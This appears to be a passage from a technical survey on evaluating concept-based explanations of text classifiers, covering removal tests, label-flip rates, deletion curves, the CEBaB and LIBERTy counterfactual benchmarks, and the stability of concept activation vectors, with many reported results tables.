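The same shortcut may help word lists do better than other kinds of names. In the 2026 experiment, word lists did significantly better than names written by a language model in five of six types of prompt. They are therefore a sensible first choice for explanations that another model will read, but people may still prefer a short phrase.

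*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends that future tests include the dummy method and more of the classifier's errors, and use tasks that the reader can't easily solve alone. The explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the reader had to separate similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. Even this result applies only to language models with up to 15 billion parameters that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger readers might use the explanations better or find more ways to bypass them.

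## Testing faithfulness by removing directions

Researchers usually check whether a concept's importance score and name are accurate for the classifier by editing the embedding, running the rest of the classifier on the edited version and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Keeping every direction, then leaving one out

The check starts with all the directions in place. Recovery accuracy is the share of texts whose predicted class stays the same when the rebuilt embedding ê replaces the original e:

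recovery accuracy = share of texts where g(ê) and g(e) give the same class

This calculation does not use the true labels. If the value is low, the directions miss something the classifier relies on, so there is little point in asking which of them matters most.

The next step is to set one activation to zero and rebuild the embedding without that direction. The toy review's embedding is 2·a + 1·b = (2.6, 0.8), and its score is 3.4. Without a, the embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the score is 2·0.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.6, so the class changes from positive to negative. Without b, the embedding is (2, 0) and the score is 3.0, so the class stays positive. The table also includes the other two toy reviews from the NMF example.

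| Review | All directions | Without a | Without b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·a | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2·a + 1·b | 3.4 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| 2·b | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

The label-flip rate of a direction is the share of texts whose predicted class changes when the direction is removed. Removing a flips two of the three reviews, which is 67% of all reviews and 100% of those where a is active, while removing b flips none. Le Bail and colleagues call the average over all texts "global" and the average over texts where the direction is active "conditional".

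A flip rate counts only changes that cross the boundary between classes. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, also includes changes that don't cross it. If a logistic function turns the toy score into a probability, removing a gives a distance of 0.61 and removing b gives 0.015. Some studies report the change in accuracy instead, which can hide flips. If a removal makes 50 right predictions wrong and 50 wrong ones right, the accuracy stays the same although 100 predictions changed.

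Removing directions can also test an explanation of a single prediction. Le Bail and colleagues describe a basketball story that a Pythia classifier labelled World instead of Sports. ClassifSAE found two active directions for Sports and one for World, and the World direction responded to the news agency tag "(AFP) AFP". The researchers conclude from the activations and the scores for each word that the tag led to the error. Removing the World direction and checking whether the prediction changes to Sports would test this more directly.

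### Removing directions one after another

A deletion curve plots the class score as directions are removed, starting with the most important. If the ranking is right, the score falls steeply at the start. An insertion curve starts with no directions and adds them in the same order, so a good ranking makes it rise steeply. For the toy review, deleting a and then b gives scores of 3.4, −0.6 and −1. Deleting b first gives 3.4, 3.0 and −1, the slower fall expected from a bad ranking.

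Jourdan and colleagues plotted both curves for COCKATIEL's directions in a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB film reviews, using ten sets of 10,000 reviews. They ranked the directions by Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that a direction accounts for. This order did better than a random order on both curves and much better than the reversed order.

The Sobol ranking therefore contains information about the classifier. But all three orders use the same directions, so the curves test only the ranking, not the choice of directions. A random order is also a weak baseline here. With only one linear layer after COCKATIEL's embeddings, gradient times activation already gives the best possible deletion order for each text. IMDB has only 50,000 reviews, so the ten sets must overlap, and the spread across them probably understates the uncertainty.

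### High recovery with no effect

Zhao and colleagues compared their method, HI-Concept, with four others on IMDB and AG News. They used ten concepts per method to explain a small transformer trained from scratch, a BERT and a T5. They measured influence as the average drop in recovery accuracy after removing one direction. When recovery is close to 100%, this drop is close to the global label-flip rate, since nearly every flip breaks a match with the original prediction. Each cell in the table gives recovery accuracy in per cent, then the drop in percentage points.

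| Data and classifier | PCA | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, small transformer | 85.2 / 0.01 | 84.4 / 1.3 | 88.8 / 11.1 |
| IMDB, BERT | 96.7 / 0.02 | 95.8 / 0.06 | 94.5 / 9.5 |
| IMDB, T5 | 98.9 / 0.02 | 60.2 / 20.2 | 99.5 / 38.3 |
| AG News, small transformer | 99.99 / 0.03 | 73.0 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 7.1 |
| AG News, BERT | 99.8 / 0.01 | 93.5 / 4.4 | 99.9 / 10.5 |
| AG News, T5 | 97.4 / 0.01 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 52.2 |

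PCA's result for the small film-review transformer was typical. Across all six rows, PCA recovered between 85% and almost 100% of the predictions, but removing one of its directions changed recovery by at most 0.03 points on average. For BERT on IMDB, PCA even recovered more predictions than HI-Concept, so anyone choosing a method by recovery accuracy alone would have picked directions that individually make almost no difference.

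A large drop can also be misleading. HI-Concept without a prediction loss preserved only 68% of BERT's predictions on AG News, yet its average drop was 17.4 points, compared with 10.5 for the full method. The T5 result on AG News also looks odd, because removing one of the ten directions flipped about half of the predictions on average. The probabilities changed by only 0.054 on average, so many of these flips were probably between classes that were nearly tied.

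Zhao and colleagues also ran the comparison on artificial images of shapes, similar to the images Yeh and colleagues used, and varied how often irrelevant shapes appeared with relevant ones. Removing a direction had a larger effect with HI-Concept than with ConceptSHAP at every level of correlation, and the gap grew from 3.3 points with no added correlation to 6.2 points with the strongest. This fits their argument that ordinary methods pick up features that merely accompany the real causes, although which shapes the directions represent can't be determined from the size of the effect.

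Their human study is weaker evidence of faithfulness. Four doctoral students read AG News articles with BERT's predictions and marked the words they thought had caused each prediction. HI-Concept gave these words an average impact score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. However, the students could only guess which words BERT had used, so the scores measure how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithful.

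### Seven classifiers and four datasets

Le Bail and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind for text. They used AG News, IMDB and two sets of tweets from TweetEval, one labelled for offensive language and one for sentiment. They fine-tuned five of their seven models and adapted the other two, Mistral and Llama, with a learned prompt. Each method had to find 20 concepts in every classifier. The label-flip rates they report are conditional.

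They also wanted to know whether each direction stands for one recognisable idea, which they measured without human judges. For each direction, a clustering algorithm splits the texts into those that activate it and those that don't. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each activating text into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between these vectors:

ConceptSim = average cosine similarity over all pairs of activating texts

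Each method's overall score weights every direction by its number of pairs of activating texts, so a direction active in only three near-identical texts can't inflate the result. Broad directions therefore have a lot of influence, and one active in 1,000 texts counts about 100 times as much as one active in 100. Le Bail and colleagues then standardise the score for each dataset, so 0 means the activating texts are no more alike than any two texts, and 1 means they are one standard deviation more alike.

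The BERT results, averaged over the four datasets, differ sharply between methods. ICA recovered 99.5% of the predictions, but removing one direction flipped only 2.5% of them, and its ConceptSim was 0.01. HI-Concept recovered 99.3% and flipped 29.7%, with a ConceptSim of 0.18. ClassifSAE recovered 97.7% and flipped 9.9%, with a ConceptSim of 0.45. The table gives the label-flip rate in per cent, then ConceptSim, for all seven models.

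| Classifier | ICA | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | Plain SAE | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 / 0.01 | 6.6 / 0.25 | 29.7 / 0.18 | 2.0 / 0.31 | 9.9 / 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2.4 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.21 | 33.8 / 0.20 | 3.4 / 0.26 | 14.0 / 0.35 |
| Pythia 410M | 2.9 / 0.02 | 4.0 / 0.19 | 16.8 / 0.14 | 2.0 / 0.27 | 14.5 / 0.38 |
| Pythia 1B | 3.6 / 0.02 | 3.9 / 0.27 | 16.8 / 0.11 | 4.3 / 0.22 | 14.9 / 0.40 |
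| GPT-J 6B | 3.1 / 0.01 | 2.9 / 0.26 | 26.2 / 0.06 | 9.0 / 0.15 | 12.0 / 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 / 0.06 | 3.5 / 0.37 | 16.4 / 0.07 | 11.6 / 0.06 | 11.3 / 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 / 0.04 | 2.4 / 0.39 | 7.3 / 0.10 | 16.0 / 0.07 | 17.6 / 0.37 |

HI-Concept flipped the most predictions on every model except Llama, while ClassifSAE had the highest ConceptSim on every model except Llama, where ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher. Influence and coherence seem to work against each other. The clearest evidence is that HI-Concept, which extends ConceptSHAP with a loss that rewards influence, had a higher flip rate and a lower ConceptSim than ConceptSHAP on all seven models. This is probably because a direction that covers most of a class carries much of the evidence for that class. Removing the direction changes the predictions for many texts, but those texts have little in common beyond their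 class. Both measures can still improve together, since ClassifSAE was more coherent than the plain SAE on every model and had a higher flip rate on all but Mistral.

Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For BERT, removing one HI-Concept direction flipped 53.0% of predictions on AG News and 38.5% on IMDB, but only 1.7% on offensive tweets, where removing one ClassifSAE direction flipped 10.3%. On IMDB, ClassifSAE's ConceptSim was slightly below HI-Concept's for three of the seven models. All the methods had about the same ConceptSim on IMDB, perhaps because the texts are all film reviews and their sentence embeddings are similar anyway.

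Averaging flip rates only over the texts where a direction is active also affects the comparison. With BERT, an average direction was active in 100% of texts for ICA, 39% for HI-Concept and 9.5% for ClassifSAE. Multiplying these percentages by the flip rates gives rough global rates, over all texts, of 2.5%, 11.6% and 0.9%. An average ClassifSAE direction therefore changes fewer predictions overall than an average ICA direction, though it changes a larger share of predictions in the texts where it is active. Conditional rates are suited to explaining the classification of one text, while global rates are better for describing what drives the classifier as a whole.

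ConceptSim depends on how the sentence encoder measures similarity. Texts about the same subject will usually score high, but a direction for sarcasm could score low even if it detected sarcasm perfectly, because sarcastic texts can be about any subject. A second measure, SentenceSim, is the average similarity between texts that share exactly k of their five most active concepts. It should rise with k if the concepts capture meaning. For GPT-J and a Pythia model, texts with the same five concepts were more similar on average under ClassifSAE than under the other methods. SentenceSim uses the same encoder as ConceptSim, so it is not an independent check.

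### Embeddings that no text produces

One objection to all these tests is that removing a direction may produce an embedding unlike any the classifier has processed. A flipped prediction may then show only how the classifier handles unfamiliar embeddings.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the embeddings of real texts fill a disc of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie in the disc, but an edit that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. The researchers found measurable shifts of this kind with three common techniques. One of these was just rebuilding embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, so the problem can affect recovery accuracy as well as removal tests.

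Such a shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, as the toy classifier ignores any movement along (1, 2). It is harmful if it activates a pathway that real texts never use, because the output may then change as the explanation predicts, but for an unrelated reason. Grant and colleagues constructed artificial cases where this happens. They also tried an extra training loss that keeps edited embeddings closer to real ones, which they describe as a first step.

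A cheaper remedy is to replace a direction's value with its average instead of zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), a study of how predictions form across layers, uses this formula:

x′ = x + P(x̄ − x)

Here x̄ is the average embedding, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen direction. The average of the three toy reviews is (1.93, 0.8). Applying the formula to direction a moves the earlier review from (2.6, 0.8) to (1.93, 0.8). Its score falls from 3.4 to 2.07 instead of −0.6, so the class no longer flips. Both results are valid, because setting a to zero tests what would happen if the concept were absent, while using the average tests what would happen if it were present to an ordinary degree.

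The strength of the objection depends on which part of the model comes after the edit. If g is a single linear layer, as in COCKATIEL, it has no hidden pathways, and removing a given amount of a direction changes the logit equally in every text. The objection is stronger for the five decoder models in the ClassifSAE benchmark, where a whole transformer block comes after the edited embedding. Zero is also a common value for a ClassifSAE direction, which is inactive in about 90% of texts.

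### Training for the test

Le Bail and colleagues point out that HI-Concept leads on removal tests partly because its removal loss approximates the label-flip rate, so the method is trained on something close to what the test measures. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with BERT on AG News, the average drop without this loss was 2.95 points, less than ConceptSHAP's 4.4, so the loss accounts for HI-Concept's whole advantage in that case. After training, Zhao and colleagues also discard directions that have almost no effect, which raises the average of the rest.

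Optimising for influence is reasonable if the user wants influence, and both groups measured it on held-out texts. The greater risk is still that part of the effect comes from the rebuilding network q rather than the classifier. Zhao and colleagues limited this risk by switching on the removal loss halfway through training and then freezing everything except the concept directions. This prevents q from learning to exaggerate a removal, but the directions can still move to where q happens to react strongly.

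A fairer test would leave out q. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a concept's direction from the last-layer embedding itself and measures the change in the classifier's confidence. On AG News, the change was 0.73 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa but only 0.03 for a Llama 2 model that was prompted rather than fine-tuned. Two rival methods each scored 0.72 on RoBERTa, so the result depended far more on the classifier than on the method.

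However, the large RoBERTa effect needs a control. Each concept in this study is the average of a cluster of vectors, which probably points in nearly the same direction as the embeddings in that cluster. Subtracting it could delete most of the embedding, and almost any classifier would then lose confidence. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) compares each removal with the removal of a random direction, which at least shows how much damage an arbitrary edit does. Its results vary greatly between settings. Removing the most prominent direction of a single-layer SAE on AG News left accuracy at 13% in one setting and 90% in another.

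### Directions that cover for each other

A low flip rate may mean only that other directions carry the same evidence. If an SAE has split "rude service" into two near-identical directions that each contribute 2 to a review's negative margin of 3, removing either one doesn't flip the prediction, but removing both does.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested for such duplicates by training a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a quantity from a network's embeddings, removing the direction the probe used, and training a new probe on what was left. The new probe was nearly as accurate as the old one in 58 of 60 runs, so the removal had not erased the information. Duplicates make large effects of removal hard to interpret, as well as small ones. If a network stores the same value in two coordinates but uses only the first, deleting the first ruins its output even though the information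 is still there.

Jiang addresses this by removing directions until no linear probe can beat chance, then comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, the targeted removals reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while the random removals reduced it by under 3%. The tasks were artificial, such as counting brackets, so the effect may differ in size for text classification. The procedure also requires labels for the quantity being probed, which methods without concept labels are meant to avoid.

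Removing groups of directions avoids that requirement. For a Pythia model on AG News, Le Bail and colleagues assigned each direction to the class that activates it most, then removed the top 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of a class's directions. Removing the plain SAE's directions did less damage than removing ClassifSAE's at first, but about as much once all of a class's directions were gone. The plain SAE had therefore captured much of the same evidence, but spread it over directions that duplicated each other. Its low flip rates in the benchmark understate the combined effect of its directions, though a reader still can't point to any one of them as the reason for a prediction.

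Image classifiers show the same pattern. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight SAE directions one at a time, and this never changed the predicted class.

### Tying the factorisation to the predictions

Ordinary NMF minimises the distance between the original and rebuilt embeddings, but that distance is a poor guide to whether the prediction stays the same. The toy review (1.2, 1.6) has a score of −0.2. If NMF rebuilds it as (1.4, 1.6), an error of 0.2, the score becomes 0.2 and the predicted class changes. If NMF instead rebuilds it as (2.2, 3.6), the error is about 11 times as large, but the score stays at −0.2.

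Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a second term to the NMF objective for image classifiers:

minimise ½·‖A − U·Wᵀ‖² + λ·KL(g(A) ‖ g(U·Wᵀ))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities from the rebuilt embeddings differ from the original ones, and λ sets the weight of this term. HI-Concept's prediction loss has a similar purpose for text.

The researchers compared FACE with CRAFT, the image method that COCKATIEL adapts to text. On images of trains that a network had classified correctly, rebuilt embeddings gave the right class every time with FACE but only 40% of the time with CRAFT. FACE also did better on deletion curves, which here track accuracy. The area above the curve on ImageNet was 0.89 for FACE and 0.75 for CRAFT. The gap was much smaller on a set of celebrity photographs with only four classes (0.64 against 0.60). Setting λ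 very high made the explanations less faithful on the two datasets with many classes.

In a later image study, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), four methods all preserved at least 99% of predictions on retinal scans and had identical insertion scores of 0.98. Only their deletion scores differed much, ranging from 0.46 to 0.95. FACE works only with convolutional networks so far. Bhusal and colleagues also did not test whether the added term makes concepts harder for people to recognise, which is a real possibility given what happened to HI-Concept's coherence on text.

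## Testing faithfulness against edited texts

Removing a direction from an embedding tests only the layers after that embedding. A stricter test is to change one concept in the text, run the whole classifier on both versions, and check whether the explanation predicted the change in the output. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB, a collection of edited restaurant reviews, for this test.

### One edit and its effect

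The dataset started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them so that one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, became negative or disappeared, while everything else stayed the same. The originals and rewrites together made 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars.

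A toy example from the paper starts with "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has four stars. Making the food negative gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", which has two. Suppose a classifier gives the two texts these probabilities:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Edited | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
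| Change | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The last row is the individual causal concept effect:

effect = f(edited text) − f(original text)

In theory, the effect is defined by comparing the original review with the one the same diner would have written after a bad meal. That second review doesn't exist, so the worker's edit is used as a substitute.

An explanation method has to predict the last row without the edited text. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual effects, averaged over all edits. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Euclidean distance covers both the direction and the size of the change. Cosine distance covers only the direction, from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one. The third, the norm difference, compares only the sizes. The lobster effect has a size of 0.81, so three simple predictions would have these errors:

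| Prediction | Euclidean | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, half the size | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Opposite direction, right size | 1.62 | 2 | 0 |
| No change | 0.81 | 1 (by convention) | 0.81 |

Explanations are compared with the classifier's behaviour rather than people's ratings, which can differ from it. Changing the description of the service from negative to positive raised the workers' ratings by an average of 0.98 stars, but raised a BERT classifier's predictions by 1.42. An explanation that predicted a rise of 0.98 would be plausible because it matched the workers' ratings, but unfaithful to the classifier.

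### Seven methods on CEBaB

The baseline borrows a real review. For the lobster edit, it looks for another review with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise, and uses the classifier's output for that review in place of the output for the edited text. A separate model predicts the aspect labels. The baseline uses no gradients or concept directions. Abraham and colleagues compared it with six other methods:

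- **Conditional average** subtracts the average output for reviews with good food from the average for reviews with bad food. If reviews with bad food also complain more about the service, the result includes some of the effect of service.
- **S-Learner** fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label.
- **TCAV**, in an adapted form, returns the sensitivity of each class to the concept instead of the share of texts with a positive sensitivity.
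- **ConceptSHAP**, also adapted, divides the class probabilities among the concepts.
- **INLP** (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept in the embedding, removes the direction it used, and repeats this ten times.
- **CausaLM** retrains the language model so that its embeddings no longer reveal the concept but keep information about a correlated one.

The table gives the errors for the five-class BERT model. The random guess is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

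| Method | Euclidean | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Conditional average | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

No method beat the borrowed review on all three distances. S-Learner had a lower Euclidean error than the borrowed review, and INLP roughly matched it on direction, but no method came close to it on size. TCAV predicted the direction no better than a random guess, and ConceptSHAP did worse.

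The ranking of the seven methods depends heavily on which distance is used. INLP ranked first on direction but did worse than a random guess on size, while ConceptSHAP ranked last on direction and third on size. The type of classifier also matters. INLP's direction error was 0.58 for RoBERTa but 1.00 for GPT-2.

With only two classes, direction is an especially crude measure. The two probabilities add up to 1, so every effect has the form (d, −d), and the cosine distance between two effects can only be 0 or 2. The borrowed review's average of 0.75 for BERT therefore means that its estimates had the wrong direction for about 38% of the edits. Yet its Euclidean error was the lowest, at 0.19 against 0.31 for the next best methods. Many edits probably barely changed the classifier's probabilities, so getting their direction wrong added little to the Euclidean error.

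Euclidean distance also shows that the baseline, a borrowed review, can do worse than predicting no change. A method that always predicted no change would have a Euclidean error equal to the average size of the real effects. CausaLM seems to have predicted almost no change for an LSTM, since its Euclidean and size errors were both 0.76 and its direction error was 1.00. The borrowed review's Euclidean error for the same classifier was 0.86. A borrowed review has the right aspect labels but differs in everything else, which adds noise.

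### Why gradients and removals miss the effect

A gradient is a rate of change, so predicting the effect of an edit also requires knowing how far the edit moves the embedding, which TCAV does not use. In the toy classifier, the gradient along direction a is 2, and we can predict an edit's effect from it only if we know how many units of a the edit adds or subtracts.

TCAV also does not use the direction of the edit. Abraham and colleagues trained each CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. TCAV therefore cannot distinguish an edit that makes the food worse from one that removes any mention of it. Making good food bad has roughly the opposite effect to making bad food good, so a prediction that suits one edit will be wrong for the other. This probably explains the average direction error of 1.00.

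INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Deleting the lobster from the toy review lowers its rating from four stars to three, while calling the lobster terrible lowers it to two, so a perfect removal would predict only half of the second drop. This fits INLP's results for BERT, where it predicted the direction of the change correctly more often than the size. Linear removal can also leave information that later, non-linear layers can use, and it can delete information about a correlated concept.

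Despite these results, TCAV may still be useful for its original purpose, testing whether a classifier is sensitive to a concept. The comparison also favours the borrowed review and S-Learner, because both receive the new aspect value and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM receive neither. The test also covers the whole classifier, so a method could describe the classification head correctly and still fail because it does not capture how an edit changes the embedding.

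The edits are imperfect. CEBaB has 176 pairs of edits that start from the same review and have the same goal, and the ratings in most pairs differ by at most one star. Even a perfect explanation would therefore have some error. Some edits also change more than the intended aspect. One worker changed "this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "this is an extremely loud restaurant", which added noise but also removed the mention of a hotel, and the rating fell from three stars to one. Another edit, recorded in CEBaB as removing a negative opinion of the ambiance, changed "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!"

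### Learning from edits

None of the original methods learned from edited texts. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a copy of the classifier to predict the effect of an edit. In the simpler version, they added a marker for the change, such as "food becomes negative", to the original review and trained the copy to return the original classifier's output for the edited review.

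They trained it on either human edits or real reviews with the required aspect labels. The table compares the results for BERT with the best earlier score on each distance measure, whichever method achieved it.

| Distance | Best earlier score | Trained on real reviews | Trained on human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Direction | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Size | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

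The extra data alone does not explain the improvement, because S-Learner's Euclidean error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73 when it also learned from human edits. But the copy is another neural network, so it can predict that bad food would lower the rating without showing how the original classifier uses information about food.

Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to write the edit, so they could run the original classifier on it. For the LSTM, the Euclidean error was 0.49 when the prompt included human edits as examples, but 0.76 when it included pairs of real reviews.

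*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with several ways of choosing a real review as the substitute text. The table gives the mean of the three distances over five classifiers, using either one substitute text per edit or the average of ten.

| Source of the substitute text | One text | Ten texts |
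|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Closest review in an embedding trained for matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Review with the same aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new aspect value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Edits written by language models were clearly better than borrowed reviews, though borrowing was up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging helped every method. Averaging ten random reviews worked better than using a single review with the right labels, which supports the idea that much of the baseline's error is noise.

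Gat and colleagues also propose a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks one change above another, the first must have the larger effect. They prove that substitute texts meet this requirement if the texts give the right output on average, but the proof cannot show that a language model's edits meet this condition. Any method that uses only observed data can fail the requirement, because an unobserved factor may influence both the concept and the rest of the text.

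Language models often change more of a text than they should. *RATE* (2024), a method for explaining the models that score chatbot answers, therefore rewrites each text twice, first changing the concept and then changing it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other because both contain the language model's stylistic habits. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) avoids writing text and instead changes the embedding to what it might have been after the edit. On CEBaB, the average effects matched those of real edits well, but averages are easier to match than effects on individual reviews because individual errors can cancel out.

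### A benchmark where one change leads to others

CEBaB edits keep the other aspects fixed, but changing one fact about a person often changes others. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces three datasets that include these knock-on effects. The texts are interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and job applicants' personal statements, and they average over 300 words. Each dataset has seven or eight concepts besides the class.

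The researchers wrote equations that describe how the concepts influence one another, with some random variation. To edit a text, they changed one concept, kept the random values fixed and recalculated the other concepts. GPT-4o then wrote a new text from the resulting concepts, using the same template and background details about the person. In one interview, changing the nurse's gender from male to female also moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care.

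The table gives the average error (again the mean of the three distances) and the share of comparisons in which the method ordered two effects correctly. The last two columns give the error for two of the five classifiers.

| Method | Error | Correct order | Error, DeBERTa | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest text, encoder trained on the classes | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Closest text, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
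| Text with the same concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Closest text, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Edit written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

Language-model edits, the best approach on CEBaB, did worse here than every method of borrowing a text. LEACE, a newer method that removes a concept's linear traces from embeddings, did even worse. The researchers tested LEACE only on the medical posts, where a symptom can be absent.

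Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit text much as people do, changing as little as possible. Such edits miss the knock-on effects in the new datasets. This is plausible, but the new benchmark has its own bias. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts available for borrowing, while Gemini wrote the edits, so borrowed texts may score better partly because they share the style of the reference texts.

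The winning method also has an advantage when the classifier is a DeBERTa model trained on the task, because its own encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same classes. Its error was lowest with that classifier, and its lead was much smaller with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o judged job applicants, language-model edits had the lower error, at 0.43 against 0.50. The reference texts for that dataset are also the least reliable, since human checkers found only 84.7% of the intended concept values in them.

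### Concepts that nobody edited

Both benchmarks can score only the concepts on their lists. CEBaB's 12,790 edits cost about $3,200 at the workers' rate, excluding labelling. *LIBERTy* needs no crowdworkers to write edits, but it does require people to choose the concepts and the equations that link them. Language models can reduce the labelling work. Gat and colleagues found that their trained matching method did equally well with aspect labels from ChatGPT. *MCCE* (2024) estimates the effects of labelled concepts when other concepts are missing from the data.

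Neither benchmark shows how well methods without concept labels predict the effect of an edit. ConceptSHAP normally finds its own directions, but both benchmarks used it with CAVs built from labelled examples. In *LIBERTy*, it ordered only 33% to 45% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, while a random order would get about half right. This is a poor result for Shapley values combined with CAVs, but it is little evidence about the directions ConceptSHAP would have found itself.

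To score an unlabelled direction on CEBaB, someone would first have to match it to one of the four aspects. If its predictions were then wrong, the cause could be either the direction or the match. A direction that matches no aspect, such as one for hotel restaurants, could not be scored.

Users can still write their own edits once they have named a direction. Deleting the news agency tag from the misclassified basketball story and rerunning the classifier would test ClassifSAE's explanation without any concept labels.

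## Checking whether the explanation is stable

Editing a text tests the explanation a method returned, but the method might have returned a different explanation with another random seed or other example texts. For example, "rude service" may drop from the most important concept to the fourth when an analyst reruns the same code. The right way to measure such changes depends on what varied between the runs.

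| What varies | Methods affected | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts | CAVs | Variance of the CAV, spread of the TCAV score |
| Concept examples | CAVs | Cosine between CAVs, sign of the sensitivity |
| Layer | All | Rank agreement of concept importances |
| Seed | NMF, SAEs and other trained methods | Cosine matching of directions |
| Number of concepts | Methods without concept labels | Share of the smaller set with a match in the larger |

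The variance of a CAV is the sum of its coordinates' variances over repeated runs. It depends on the vector's length, so it is a poor way to compare methods that return vectors of different lengths. Cosine similarity does not depend on length and is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two runs rank the concepts identically. With five concepts, swapping the top two lowers it to 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two. Since readers mostly look at the top of the list, it helps to also report how many of the top concepts the runs share.

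### How many random texts a CAV needs

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that when the concept texts stay fixed, the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random texts. Using ten times as many random texts therefore reduces the variance to about a tenth.

They tested this on IMDB film reviews with a BERT classifier and SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value, each with new random texts. The variance fell roughly as predicted in both models. At BERT's layer 4, the fitted curve was 3.27/N for the difference of means and 4.27/N + 0.096 for logistic regression. At N = 300, the constant made up most of the logistic regression's remaining variance. The theory predicts no constant, so the variance may still have been falling slowly.

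### Why the TCAV score can keep changing

A steadier vector does not always give a steadier TCAV score, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. For example, the toy classifier's difference-of-means CAV had a sensitivity of 0.4. If each coordinate of the random texts varies independently with a variance of 1, the sensitivity has a variance of (2² + 1²)/N = 5/N, where N is the number of random texts. The sensitivity is then positive in 79% of runs with 20 random texts and in 99% of runs with 200.

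The toy classifier is insensitive to a concept whose true direction is (1, 2). The estimated sensitivity varies around zero, so it is positive in half of the runs, whether N is 20 or 200,000. Because the head is linear, the TCAV score is 0 in some runs and 1 in others.

If the remaining layers are non-linear, only the texts with sensitivities near zero keep changing sign. Their sensitivities all depend on the same CAV, so the changes don't average out. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling in most of their settings. With logistic regression at BERT's layer 4, it levelled off at about 0.023, a standard deviation of 0.15. With the difference of means, the plateau almost disappeared, and the standard deviation at N = 300 was about 0.04. Texts near zero may therefore not be the only cause, since the variance left in the logistic regression's CAVs could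 also have kept the scores changing.

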